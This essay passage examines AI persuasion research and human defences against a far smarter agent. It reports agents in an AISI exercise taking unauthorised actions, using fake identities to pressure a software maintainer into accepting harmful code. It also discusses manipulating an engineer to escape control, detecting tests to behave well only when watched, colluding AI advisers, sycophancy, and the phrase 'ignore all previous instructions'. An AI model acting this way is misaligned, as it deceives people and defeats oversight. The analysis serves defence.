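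In the first experiment, a version of GPT-4o without its safeguards lowered people's belief in a conspiracy theory by 12.1 points when it argued against the theory and raised belief by 13.6 points when it argued for it. The two effects did not differ reliably in size. The standard version of GPT-4o, with its safeguards, promoted conspiracy theories just as readily and about as effectively. People also rated the AI that misled them as more informative and collaborative than the one that corrected them, and their trust in AI increased more after talking to it.

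Although the misleading AI persuaded many people that their theory might be true, the accurate AI more often got people to give theirs up. In the first experiment, 16% of those who heard the case against their theory changed their belief by 40 points or more, compared with 7% of those who heard the case for it.

In the third experiment, Costello and colleagues told the AI to use only accurate and truthful arguments. The share of its claims in favour of the theories that were plainly false fell from 23% to 6%. Its arguments for the theories then raised belief by 4.6 points, about two-thirds less than without the instruction. Its arguments against them still lowered belief by 11 points, which was little or no reduction.

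This seems to conflict with the 2025 result that invented information added nothing. The difference probably lies in the subjects. Someone arguing for or against a rise in the minimum wage can find plenty of true things to say, so they don't need to lie, but they would soon run out if they were arguing that the government controls people's behaviour by spraying chemicals from aircraft.

Even the AI instructed to be truthful moved people towards theories that were nearly all false. This may be partly because it still made some false claims, but an AI can also mislead by choosing which true facts to mention. A rule against lying therefore helps a good deal but doesn't guarantee that people end up better informed. In all these experiments, the AI also argued for whichever side the researchers assigned. It might therefore have been manipulating people even when everything it said was true, according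 to accounts that judge manipulation by how the influencer chooses its method.

### From opinions to actions

An AI that wanted power would usually need to influence what people do as well as what they think. During the 2024 American presidential campaign and the 2025 campaigns in Canada and Poland, researchers had people talk to an AI that supported one of the leading candidates. According to PCtipp's *KI-Chatbots können Wahlen stark beeinflussen*, an AI that supported Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters 3.9 points towards her, and effects among the 1,530 Canadians and 2,118 Poles were about 10 points. In Vanguard's *AI chatbots can influence voters* (2025), Rand, one of the senior researchers, says that about one in ten people in Canada and Poland switched their voting intention, and about one in 25 in the United States. He added that voting intentions are not the same as votes.

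*Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) measured behaviour by asking 14,779 British adults to sign real petitions on subjects such as nuclear disarmament and animal welfare. To count as having signed, participants had to go to a separate website, enter their name and email address, and agree to receive updates from the organisation. A conversation with an AI, averaging about seven minutes, raised the share who signed by 12.8 percentage points in one experiment and 19.7 in another.

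The methods that changed opinions most differed from those that produced the most signatures. Telling the AI to supply facts about the issue was among the best strategies for changing opinions but the worst of eight for getting people to sign, although it still raised signing by 16.2 points. Letting the AI mix all the techniques raised signing the most, by 23.7 points. The other strategies included getting people to plan exactly when and how they would act, and leading them from small commitments to larger ones.

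Opinions changed mostly among people who had not supported the petition, while the extra signatures came mostly from people who already did. So in many cases the AI got people to act on a view they already held. This is milder than reversing their convictions, and is much like a friend reminding you to vote. But it would still be useful to an AI seeking power, which might find it easier to organise sympathisers than to convert opponents.

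### Influence outside the survey

All of these participants had agreed to have a conversation. *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views* (Kalla, 2026) tested what happens when people use a chatbot for their own purposes and it tries to influence them without saying so. It randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first had a chatbot that argued against their view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second had an ordinary chatbot, and the third had an ordinary chatbot followed by a single conversation in which an AI openly tried to persuade them.

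After eight weeks, the hidden persuasion changed opinions by 0.034 standard deviations. The single open conversation changed them by 0.36, about ten times as much. On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the shifts were 1 and 21 percentage points. Kalla concludes that survey experiments probably overstate the danger to democracy, because a chatbot can't force its users into a debate.

In this setting, weeks of repeated contact did not produce the large effect that would have built up if each conversation had added a few lasting points. Concealment didn't make the AI powerful either, although many people regard hidden influence as the most dangerous kind. But the chatbot waited for its users to bring up the policy. An agent with stronger motives could raise the topic itself, though it would then be easier to notice.

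Several commentators think the main obstacle to AI persuasion is getting people's attention. Simon (2026), in *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet*, cites an estimate that persuading one voter with an AI costs between $48 and $75, including the cost of reaching people, which is a meaningful but not dramatic saving over the $100 it costs by traditional methods. Tadepalli (2026), in *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, reports that only 1.7% of voters replied when one American campaign had chatbots text them in 2026.

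Tadepalli also finds no sign of AI persuasion in the 2026 midterm election results. Republicans spent about 90% of the money that went to AI-generated advertisements, yet polls underestimated the Democrats by about four points in key races. This is weak evidence, since many other things affect an election and an advertisement is not a conversation. Tadepalli points out that the foreign influence campaigns in OpenAI's first report on the subject attracted almost no real audience. But OpenAI could report only the campaigns it caught, and a skilful one might be harder to catch.

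In these cases, people had decided that the AI should persuade someone. But in July 2026, AISI found AI agents trying to influence real people without being told to. AISI's *Incident Report* describes a cybersecurity exercise that the institute ran 122 times with several models. In 10 runs, agents took unauthorised actions aimed at real people or organisations. In the most serious case, an agent tried to get harmful code into an open-source project. It created fake identities and used them to pressure one of the project's maintainers, who decide which changes to accept. The maintainer refused, and AISI found no evidence that any of the agents' actions caused real harm.

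The conditions were unusual. AISI had given the agents internet access and switched off some of the developers' safety filters. In several runs, a mistake in the instructions led the agent to believe it could not succeed without going beyond the task. AISI also can't be certain whether the agent thought the people it contacted were real or part of the test. Even so, the incident is evidence that an AI may choose manipulation as a means to some other goal. Persuasion experiments can't show this because the researchers give the AI the goal of persuading.

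The incident is less impressive as evidence of ability. Human fraudsters routinely use fake identities, and an alert person saw that something was wrong with the code. But an agent that fails with one person can approach another. If each of 100 maintainers independently had a 3% chance of giving in, the chance that at least one would is about 95%. AISI notes that in several cases the margin between failure and success was narrow and depended on people's vigilance.

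### How far the results extend to a far smarter agent

Today's AI systems are not far smarter than humans at everything, and their lead in persuasion varies. They were better than human strangers at persuading paid volunteers in typed conversations, mostly on policy questions about which many people have no strong feelings. None of the debaters they competed against was trying to persuade a friend, a patient or a colleague, and Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that people whose audience already trusts them might do better. Spoken or face-to-face conversation could also change the result. The AI's lead was somewhat smaller among participants who already knew more about the issue.

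The AI's advantage in the experiments probably can't grow much further through longer replies. At 294 words per reply and about six replies, the AI sent roughly 1,800 words in 14 minutes. Tripling that would mean about 380 words a minute, which is faster than most people read, and the person also has to write back. A far smarter agent would therefore need better arguments, better timing or a better understanding of the individual to gain more influence.

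The trend in model size suggests steady but modest gains in persuasiveness. If each tenfold increase in computing power kept adding 1.6 points, a millionfold increase would add about 10, roughly doubling the effect of a typical conversation in the 2025 experiments. Such an AI would be a formidable campaigner, but many people would still not change their minds. However, the models in those experiments covered only about five tenfold steps, and all of them were language models with broadly similar abilities. The trend is therefore little evidence about an agent with an ability they lacked, such as working out from a few replies what a person was afraid of.

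Experiments in which AI systems interact hint at which abilities matter. In *Communicate-Predict-Act*, Shoresh, Kraus and Loewenstein (2026) had eight language models play 928 games that mixed cooperation with competition, such as forming coalitions or sharing a fishery. In each round, the models talked in pairs, predicted one another's moves and then acted. The highest-rated model did better than the lowest-rated one about three times in four. When the models could not talk, the differences between them shrank.

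A model's influence on the others' reasoning predicted its success better than how accurately it anticipated their moves or how far ahead it planned. This fits the persuasion results, in which saying more helped much more than knowing the listener. But another AI model rated the influence, and no humans took part, so the finding might not hold when an AI deals with people.

Average effects may also be the wrong thing to extrapolate. An AI trying to win an election would have to change millions of people's views slightly, and the experiments are fairly informative about that. An AI trying to escape its developers' control might need to influence only one engineer, but far more strongly, over months and with knowledge of her debts, grievances and ambitions. No ethical experiment could test this fully, because the researchers would have to try to ruin someone. The nearest evidence comes from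 the people who changed most, such as the 7% who moved at least 40 points towards a conspiracy theory after one conversation with a model that other systems have since overtaken. Those people had chosen a theory they were already unsure about, and an engineer who is sure of her duties might be much harder to persuade.

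## Whether the less intelligent party can protect itself

When an AI tries to influence an engineer, she can defend herself by judging whether it seems honest, considering why it is telling her something, asking awkward questions and talking to her colleagues. People developed these ordinary social skills for dealing with other people. How well they work against a far smarter agent depends partly on human abilities, but two theoretical results are also relevant because they describe what a listener can achieve against a speaker of any ability.

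### A judge who knows the case is biased

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, the economists Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) ask whether a speaker can steer a perfectly rational listener who knows exactly what the speaker is doing. In their main example, a prosecutor wants as many convictions as possible. The judge wants to convict the guilty and acquit the innocent, and she minds both kinds of mistake equally. Both think that 30% of defendants are guilty. The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which forensic tests to order and which witnesses to call, but the law makes him report whatever he finds.

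Without an investigation, the judge acquits everyone, because each defendant is more likely innocent than guilty. With a perfect investigation, she convicts 30%. The prosecutor can do better with an investigation that he deliberately makes imperfect. It always points to guilt when the defendant is guilty, but it also points to guilt for three in seven of the innocent. Out of 100 defendants, the results are:

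| | Points to guilt | Points to innocence |
|---|---|---|
| 30 guilty defendants | 30 | 0 |
| 70 innocent defendants | 30 | 40 |

The judge knows all of this. When the investigation points to guilt, she works out that the chance of guilt is 30 in 60, or 50%. She is then indifferent between the two verdicts, and the model assumes she convicts. (If she didn't, the prosecutor could make the evidence slightly stronger.) So she convicts 60 people out of 100, although she knows only 30 are guilty.

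She correctly convicts 30 guilty people and acquits 40 innocent people, so she is right in 70 cases out of 100. She would also have been right 70 times if she had heard no evidence and acquitted everyone. The prosecutor has steered her, but by her own standard she is no worse off than if he had presented no evidence. The 30 innocent people she convicts are much worse off. She has also missed the benefit of the perfect investigation, which would have made her right every time.

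The prosecutor chooses his investigation only for its effect on the judge, much as the AI that sold heat pumps chose its sentences. But the judge already reasons perfectly, so being more intelligent wouldn't help her. The prosecutor's influence comes from controlling the evidence, so he could have the same influence over someone as intelligent as he is.

The model also puts a ceiling on this influence, however intelligent the prosecutor is. A rational judge's estimates of guilt must average out to the 30% she started with. If she convicts only when the chance of guilt is at least t, and t is above 0.3, the highest conviction rate he can achieve is

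0.3 / t.

With t at 0.5, this gives a conviction rate of 60%. If she requires 90% certainty, the rate falls to about 33%, and she convicts only about three innocent people per hundred defendants.

She can also gain by keeping her threshold t secret. In a working paper about a judge who dislikes losses more than she likes gains, Robertson finds that the prosecutor can't persuade her at all if he underestimates this dislike. With the original numbers, for example, his evidence raises her belief in guilt to exactly 50%, so she acquits everyone if she secretly needs 60%. Suppose he thinks her threshold is equally likely to be 50% or 90%. Evidence designed for the lower threshold would win convictions in 30% of cases on average, and evidence designed for the higher one would win them in 33%. He therefore does best by giving her much better evidence than he would if he knew her threshold was 50%.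 A far smarter agent might weaken this protection by working out her threshold from her earlier verdicts.

### What real listeners get wrong

The judge is safe because she knows how the prosecutor chose the evidence, he can't hide or falsify the result, and she reasons correctly about probabilities. A courtroom comes fairly close to the model because American prosecutors have to disclose evidence that favours the accused (Kamenica, 2019, *Bayesian Persuasion and Information Design*), but most conversations don't.

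Suppose the prosecutor uses a test that points to guilt for every defendant, and the judge thinks it is reliable. She convicts all 100 defendants, though only 30 are guilty, so she would have done far better to hear nothing. A shopper makes a similar mistake when he trusts five glowing reviews without knowing how many bad ones the seller deleted.

The model also assumes that the listener can list the possible states of the world, which is easy when a defendant is either guilty or innocent. One participant in *Bayesian persuasion*, a LessWrong thread that applies the model to persuasive AI, expects listing them to be practically impossible in most cases. It would be even harder if some of the options don't fit human concepts, as Conitzer suspects.

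Still, a listener can get part of the judge's protection by asking what the speaker would have said if the opposite were true. If a salesman would have praised the car whether or not it was sound, his praise is no evidence that it is. The listener needs some discipline and some idea of what the speaker wants, but she doesn't need to be as clever as he is.

### Checking a claim without being able to work it out

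The weaker party can sometimes do much better than discounting what it hears. *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems* (Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff, 1989) describes a prover with unlimited computing power that tries to convince a verifier with limited time. The verifier may ask questions and toss coins. The procedure is an interactive proof if the verifier almost always accepts true claims and almost never accepts false ones, whatever the prover does.

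The textbook chapter *Interactive proofs* gives an everyday example. Marla says she can taste the difference between Coke and Pepsi. While her back is turned, Arthur pours one of each and randomly chooses which goes on the left. She tastes both and tells him which is which. They do this 50 times. If she can't tell them apart, she has almost no chance of getting all 50 right, so if she does, Arthur learns that she can, even if he can't taste any difference himself.

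A mathematical version concerns graphs, which are sets of points with lines between some of them, like a map of who knows whom in a village. Two graphs have the same structure if renumbering the points of one can turn it into the other. Suppose six people form either a ring in which each knows only their two neighbours, or two separate groups of three in which everyone knows each other. Each person knows exactly two others in both cases, but no renumbering turns the ring into the two groups.

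With six points, anyone can see this. Fifty points can be renumbered in about 3 × 10^64 ways. Some methods are much faster than trying them all, but no known method is fast for every pair of large graphs.

Suppose an AI tells a woman that two large graphs, A and B, differ in structure. She can't work this out herself, but she can test the claim.

1. She secretly tosses a coin to choose A or B.
2. She renumbers the points of the chosen graph at random and shows the AI the result.
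3. The AI has to say which graph she started from.

If the two graphs differ in structure, a powerful enough AI can always tell which one was shuffled. If they have the same structure, a shuffled copy of A looks exactly like a shuffled copy of B, so the AI can only guess, and it will be wrong half the time. After 20 rounds, a false claim that the graphs differ has a 1 in 2^20 chance of surviving, or about one in a million. Goldreich, Micali and Wigderson prove in *Proofs that Yield Nothing But Their Validity* (1991) that no strategy gives the AI a better chance.

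The woman needs to trust only the randomness of her own coin tosses, as Goldwasser and colleagues put it. She doesn't have to trust the AI or understand how it tells graphs apart. If the AI could see the coin, it would pass every time, even if its claim were false. Choosing A or B in her head would also be unsafe, because people are bad at choosing at random. If the AI could guess her choice 90% of the time, a false claim would survive 20 rounds about 12% of the time.

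The verifier's questions must be unpredictable. *Interactive proofs* explains that if they follow a fixed rule, the prover could write out the whole conversation beforehand, so the questions add nothing to an ordinary written proof. With random questions, the verifier can check far more. Shamir (1992) proved in *IP = PSPACE* that the claims a verifier can check in a reasonable time are exactly those that a computer could settle with a reasonable amount of memory, even if it needed an astronomical amount of time. For many board games with a limited number of moves, this means that someone who could never find a winning strategy for the first player could still check that one exists.

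This is good evidence against the idea that a large enough gap always leaves the weaker side helpless. But most social and political claims are very different from claims about graphs. The test works because the claim is exact, both sides can see each entire graph, and the woman can make up new questions whose answers she already knows. If an AI says that a treaty will keep the peace for thirty years, people may disagree about what counts as peace, nobody can see all the relevant facts, and nobody has a set of similar treaties with known results to test the AI on.

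Even a perfect proof doesn't stop an AI from proving only the welcome facts about its flood barrier.

Claims about an AI's abilities are easier to test, as Marla's was. Suppose an AI says it reports every unfair clause in a town's contracts. The town clerk could write 20 unfair clauses and hide them among the real ones. An AI that let half the unfair clauses through would have about a one-in-a-million chance of reporting all 20, unless it could tell which the clerk had planted.

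### How well people detect lies

When people can't check a claim, they often judge the person making it, but they are not very good at this. *Accuracy of Deception Judgments* (Bond and DePaulo, 2006) combined the results of 206 documents in which 24,483 people tried to tell lies from truths in real time, without training or special aids. They were right 54% of the time, compared with the 50% expected from guessing. They recognised 47% of the lies and 61% of the truths.

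The effect is real, and Bond and DePaulo calculate that it is slightly larger than most effects in social psychology meta-analyses, but it gives little practical protection. *Why Do Lie Catchers Fail* (2011) adds that accuracy varies little between settings or individuals.

People who seem gifted at detecting lies may just be lucky. Someone who guesses whether each of 20 statements is a lie has a 2% chance of getting at least 15 right, so about 20 out of 1,000 guessers would score 75% or more. Science News' *Lie defectives* reports that in a follow-up by Bond and DePaulo, the best individual scores were around 75%, no higher than the best scores guessing would have produced. Experienced judges did no better than inexperienced ones.

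In most of these experiments, half of the statements are lies. *A Fresh View of the Veracity Effect in Deception Research* (2025) reanalyses the 2006 data, taking into account this proportion and people's tendency to believe what they hear. If only one statement in ten were a lie, and people still recognised 47% of lies and 61% of truths, they would call 47 lies and 351 truths false out of 1,000 statements. Only 12% of the statements they called false would be lies, hardly better than the 10% they would get by picking statements at random. A speaker who mostly tells the truth can therefore hide an occasional lie quite easily.

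The experiments involve people lying to people, usually about things that don't matter much. An AI needn't blush or hesitate, so the figure for AI could be lower. Participants who argued with persuasive AIs had almost no sense of which ones were making false claims. But the experiments leave out much of what people do about lies in real life, such as phoning the supposed employer or looking up the price, and these checks don't depend on the speaker's manner.

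### Telling a person from a machine

People also have trouble telling whether they are talking to a person. In 1950, Alan Turing proposed a test in which an interrogator exchanges text messages with a human and a machine, both of which try to seem human. Jones and Bergen (2025), in *Large Language Models Pass the Turing Test*, ran this test with 126 students and 158 online workers. In each of the 1,023 games analysed, an interrogator talked to both partners at once for up to five minutes and then decided which was human.

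| AI system | How often interrogators took it for the human |
|---|---|
| GPT-4.5, with a persona | 73% |
| LLaMa-3.1, with a persona | 56% |
| LLaMa-3.1, without a persona | 38% |
| GPT-4.5, without a persona | 36% |
| ELIZA, a simple program from the 1960s | 23% |
| GPT-4o, without a persona | 21% |

Models given the persona were instructed to behave like an introverted young person who knows internet culture and uses slang. When GPT-4.5 had this persona, interrogators picked the real human only 27% of the time, below the 50% expected from random guessing.

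The interrogators' ordinary social skills didn't help them much. They made small talk in 61% of games, more than they used any other strategy, and asked about opinions, feelings, humour or experiences in half. Questions about human experience were among the least effective. Interrogators did best when they said something bizarre to see the reaction, or typed commands such as "ignore all previous instructions". People who knew more about language models or used chatbots more often were not consistently better at the test.

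Five minutes is short, and a friend of the human would have had much better questions to ask. GPT-4.5 also did far worse without the persona instructions that people had written for it. But newer systems have overtaken GPT-4.5, and an agent far smarter than humans could presumably write its own persona. People who want to know whether they are dealing with a machine will probably need another method, such as meeting in person or having someone they trust confirm the other party's identity.

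### Flattery

People often decide whom to trust by how a conversation makes them feel. In *Alignment Without Understanding*, Du, Xie and colleagues (2025) define AI sycophancy as agreeing with or validating users too much or too uncritically. They argue that today's systems do this because of how developers train them, while human flatterers usually want something in return. They cite studies in which people enjoyed flattery from a computer and rated the computer more highly even when they knew the praise was insincere or inaccurate, so recognizing flattery doesn't make people immune to it.

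People's ratings are a poor guide to whether an AI serves them well. In experiments by Costello and colleagues, for instance, participants rated the AI that misled them about conspiracy theories as more collaborative than the one that corrected them. Flattery may not change people's opinions, since Frantzi and colleagues found no link between the two when an AI did the flattering. It may have more effect on whom people consult next time.

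Du and colleagues describe a difference between AI and human flattery that matters for self-protection. Human flattery often happens in front of other people, who may laugh at it, while AI flattery usually has no witnesses. A man whose chatbot calls his business plan brilliant would therefore do well to show the conversation to someone he trusts.

Flattery from an AI is also mostly reactive, in that the system agrees with views the user has already revealed. Some models even give up a correct position when the user objects. A user can therefore get a more honest answer by hiding his view, for example by presenting the business plan as a competitor's. Hiding information protects him, as it does the judge who hides her threshold and the woman who hides her coin. But a far smarter agent might guess from his description that the plan was his.

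### Protections that don't depend on reading character

People have long relied mostly on other people when dealing with experts and strangers whose character they can't read. This takes social skills they use with each other, such as sharing warnings, choosing advisers and keeping to agreed rules.

An AI that tells the same lie to enough people can damage its reputation even if almost nobody detects the lie. Suppose each listener has only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being able to prove that the AI lied. If it tells the lie in a million conversations, about 100 people will be able to prove it. If they tell others, people can stop trusting every copy of the system at once. Kamenica mentions research on when the desire for a good reputation lets a speaker who faces a series of listeners commit to a policy.

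But reputation offers little protection against a lie told once, to one engineer. It also fails against an agent that acts under false names, as one did in AISI's exercise, or an agent that soon won't need anyone's trust.

**Independent advisers.** The courtroom example changes if a defence lawyer can also order tests. After the prosecutor's investigation, the judge thinks each of the 60 accused is 50% likely to be guilty. Any further test that made her less sure of some people's guilt would lead her to acquit them, so the defence orders one. If she then leans towards acquitting someone but still has doubts, the prosecutor orders another test in the hope of a conviction. As long as any doubt remains, one of the lawyers can gain by adding evidence, so in the model they stop only when the judge knows the truth. Neither lawyer needs to be honest by nature, and the judge doesn't need to be as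 clever as either of them.

This holds only if the lawyers want opposite things and can order any test they like. More generally, Kamenica reports that when every adviser can always add to the evidence, colluding advisers never reveal more than competing ones. When advisers can't freely add evidence, competition may not help. He regards this as qualified support for the common belief that competition brings out information.

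An adviser can also be useful without knowing much, because the manipulator hasn't been talking to him. A grandmother who has just heard that her grandson is in a foreign hospital may be too frightened to think clearly. A neighbour who knows nothing about fraud can still suggest that she phone the boy.

Many countries let people who buy from a door-to-door seller cancel within a few days. Similar time to reflect could help against AI, since the AI in the debating experiments led because it could say so much in a short time, and most of its effect had faded months later. A delay also gives people time to ask someone else. It protects them less if the agent can keep contacting them while they think, and a faster agent can use the pause to prepare. It would therefore be safer to have a fixed rule that nobody grants a request for money or access in the same conversation.

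**Institutions.** Much of the judge's safety comes from the law that forces the prosecutor to disclose what he finds, and she couldn't have got the same protection by studying his face.

Institutions can also limit what any one person can give away. An AI that approaches the maintainers of 100 software projects, each of whom has a 3% chance of giving in, will probably succeed somewhere if one maintainer can approve a change alone. If every change needs two maintainers who decide independently, its chance of succeeding anywhere falls to about 9%, and with three it falls to about 0.3%. These last two figures are too low if the same story would fool all the maintainers of a project, or if the second tends to approve whatever the first approved.

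Rules like these are slow and annoying, so people get around them. An AI could also try to influence whoever writes the rules. But it would usually have to persuade many people over a long time, partly in public, so others would have more chances to notice than they would with a private conversation.

Developers can put an AI through thousands of invented situations before anyone relies on it, which nobody can do with a human adviser. But passing a test is weaker evidence than failing one. If an AI deceives people in one conversation out of 2,000, it has about a 22% chance of getting through 3,000 test conversations without deceiving anyone. At that rate, it would deceive people about 5,000 times in ten million real conversations.

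An AI that can recognise tests is a bigger problem, for the same reason that the AI in the graph test must not see the coin. It could behave well whenever it thought someone was checking. But if it recognised 99% of 3,000 tests, it would still mistake about 30 for real use, and the developers could catch it if it misbehaved in any of these. To avoid being caught, it would have to recognise nearly every test or misbehave very rarely.

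### When the advisers and tests are AIs too

As AI systems improve, people may need other AIs to tell them whether a contract is fair, a scientific claim is correct or a test result indicates deception. But if people can't judge a far smarter agent, it isn't obvious how they could judge the AI that advises them about it.

The danger is greatest when the advisers share a weakness. Suppose that each AI adviser misses 10% of an agent's false claims. If their mistakes are independent, three advisers together miss only 0.1%. But suppose that half of each adviser's mistakes come from a shared blind spot, perhaps because their developers trained them on similar data. Two advisers then miss about 5.3% of the false claims, three miss about 5%, and adding more advisers cannot bring the figure below 5%. Advisers that also shared a goal could deliberately cover for one another. The agent might also be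 able to persuade or deceive the advisers as it would a person.

The two theoretical results partly answer the question. The defence lawyer was useful to the judge because he wanted the opposite of what the prosecutor wanted, so people may be able to use AI advisers they don't trust, as long as the advisers' aims really conflict. Interactive proofs go further, because the verifier needs no adviser. But it is hard to confirm that two AIs have conflicting aims, particularly if one company made both, and few of the claims people care about have an interactive proof.

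People can also keep some checks that no AI carries out. A town can measure the water behind its flood barrier with a painted pole. Two engineers can hold separate physical keys, and officials can meet in a room without computers. An older, less capable AI that people have studied for years might be a better adviser than a smarter new one, at least on questions it can handle. None of this helps with a claim that only a far smarter agent could evaluate and whose consequences will take decades to appear. People can still refuse to act on such a claim, but they lose the benefit if the agent was telling the truth.
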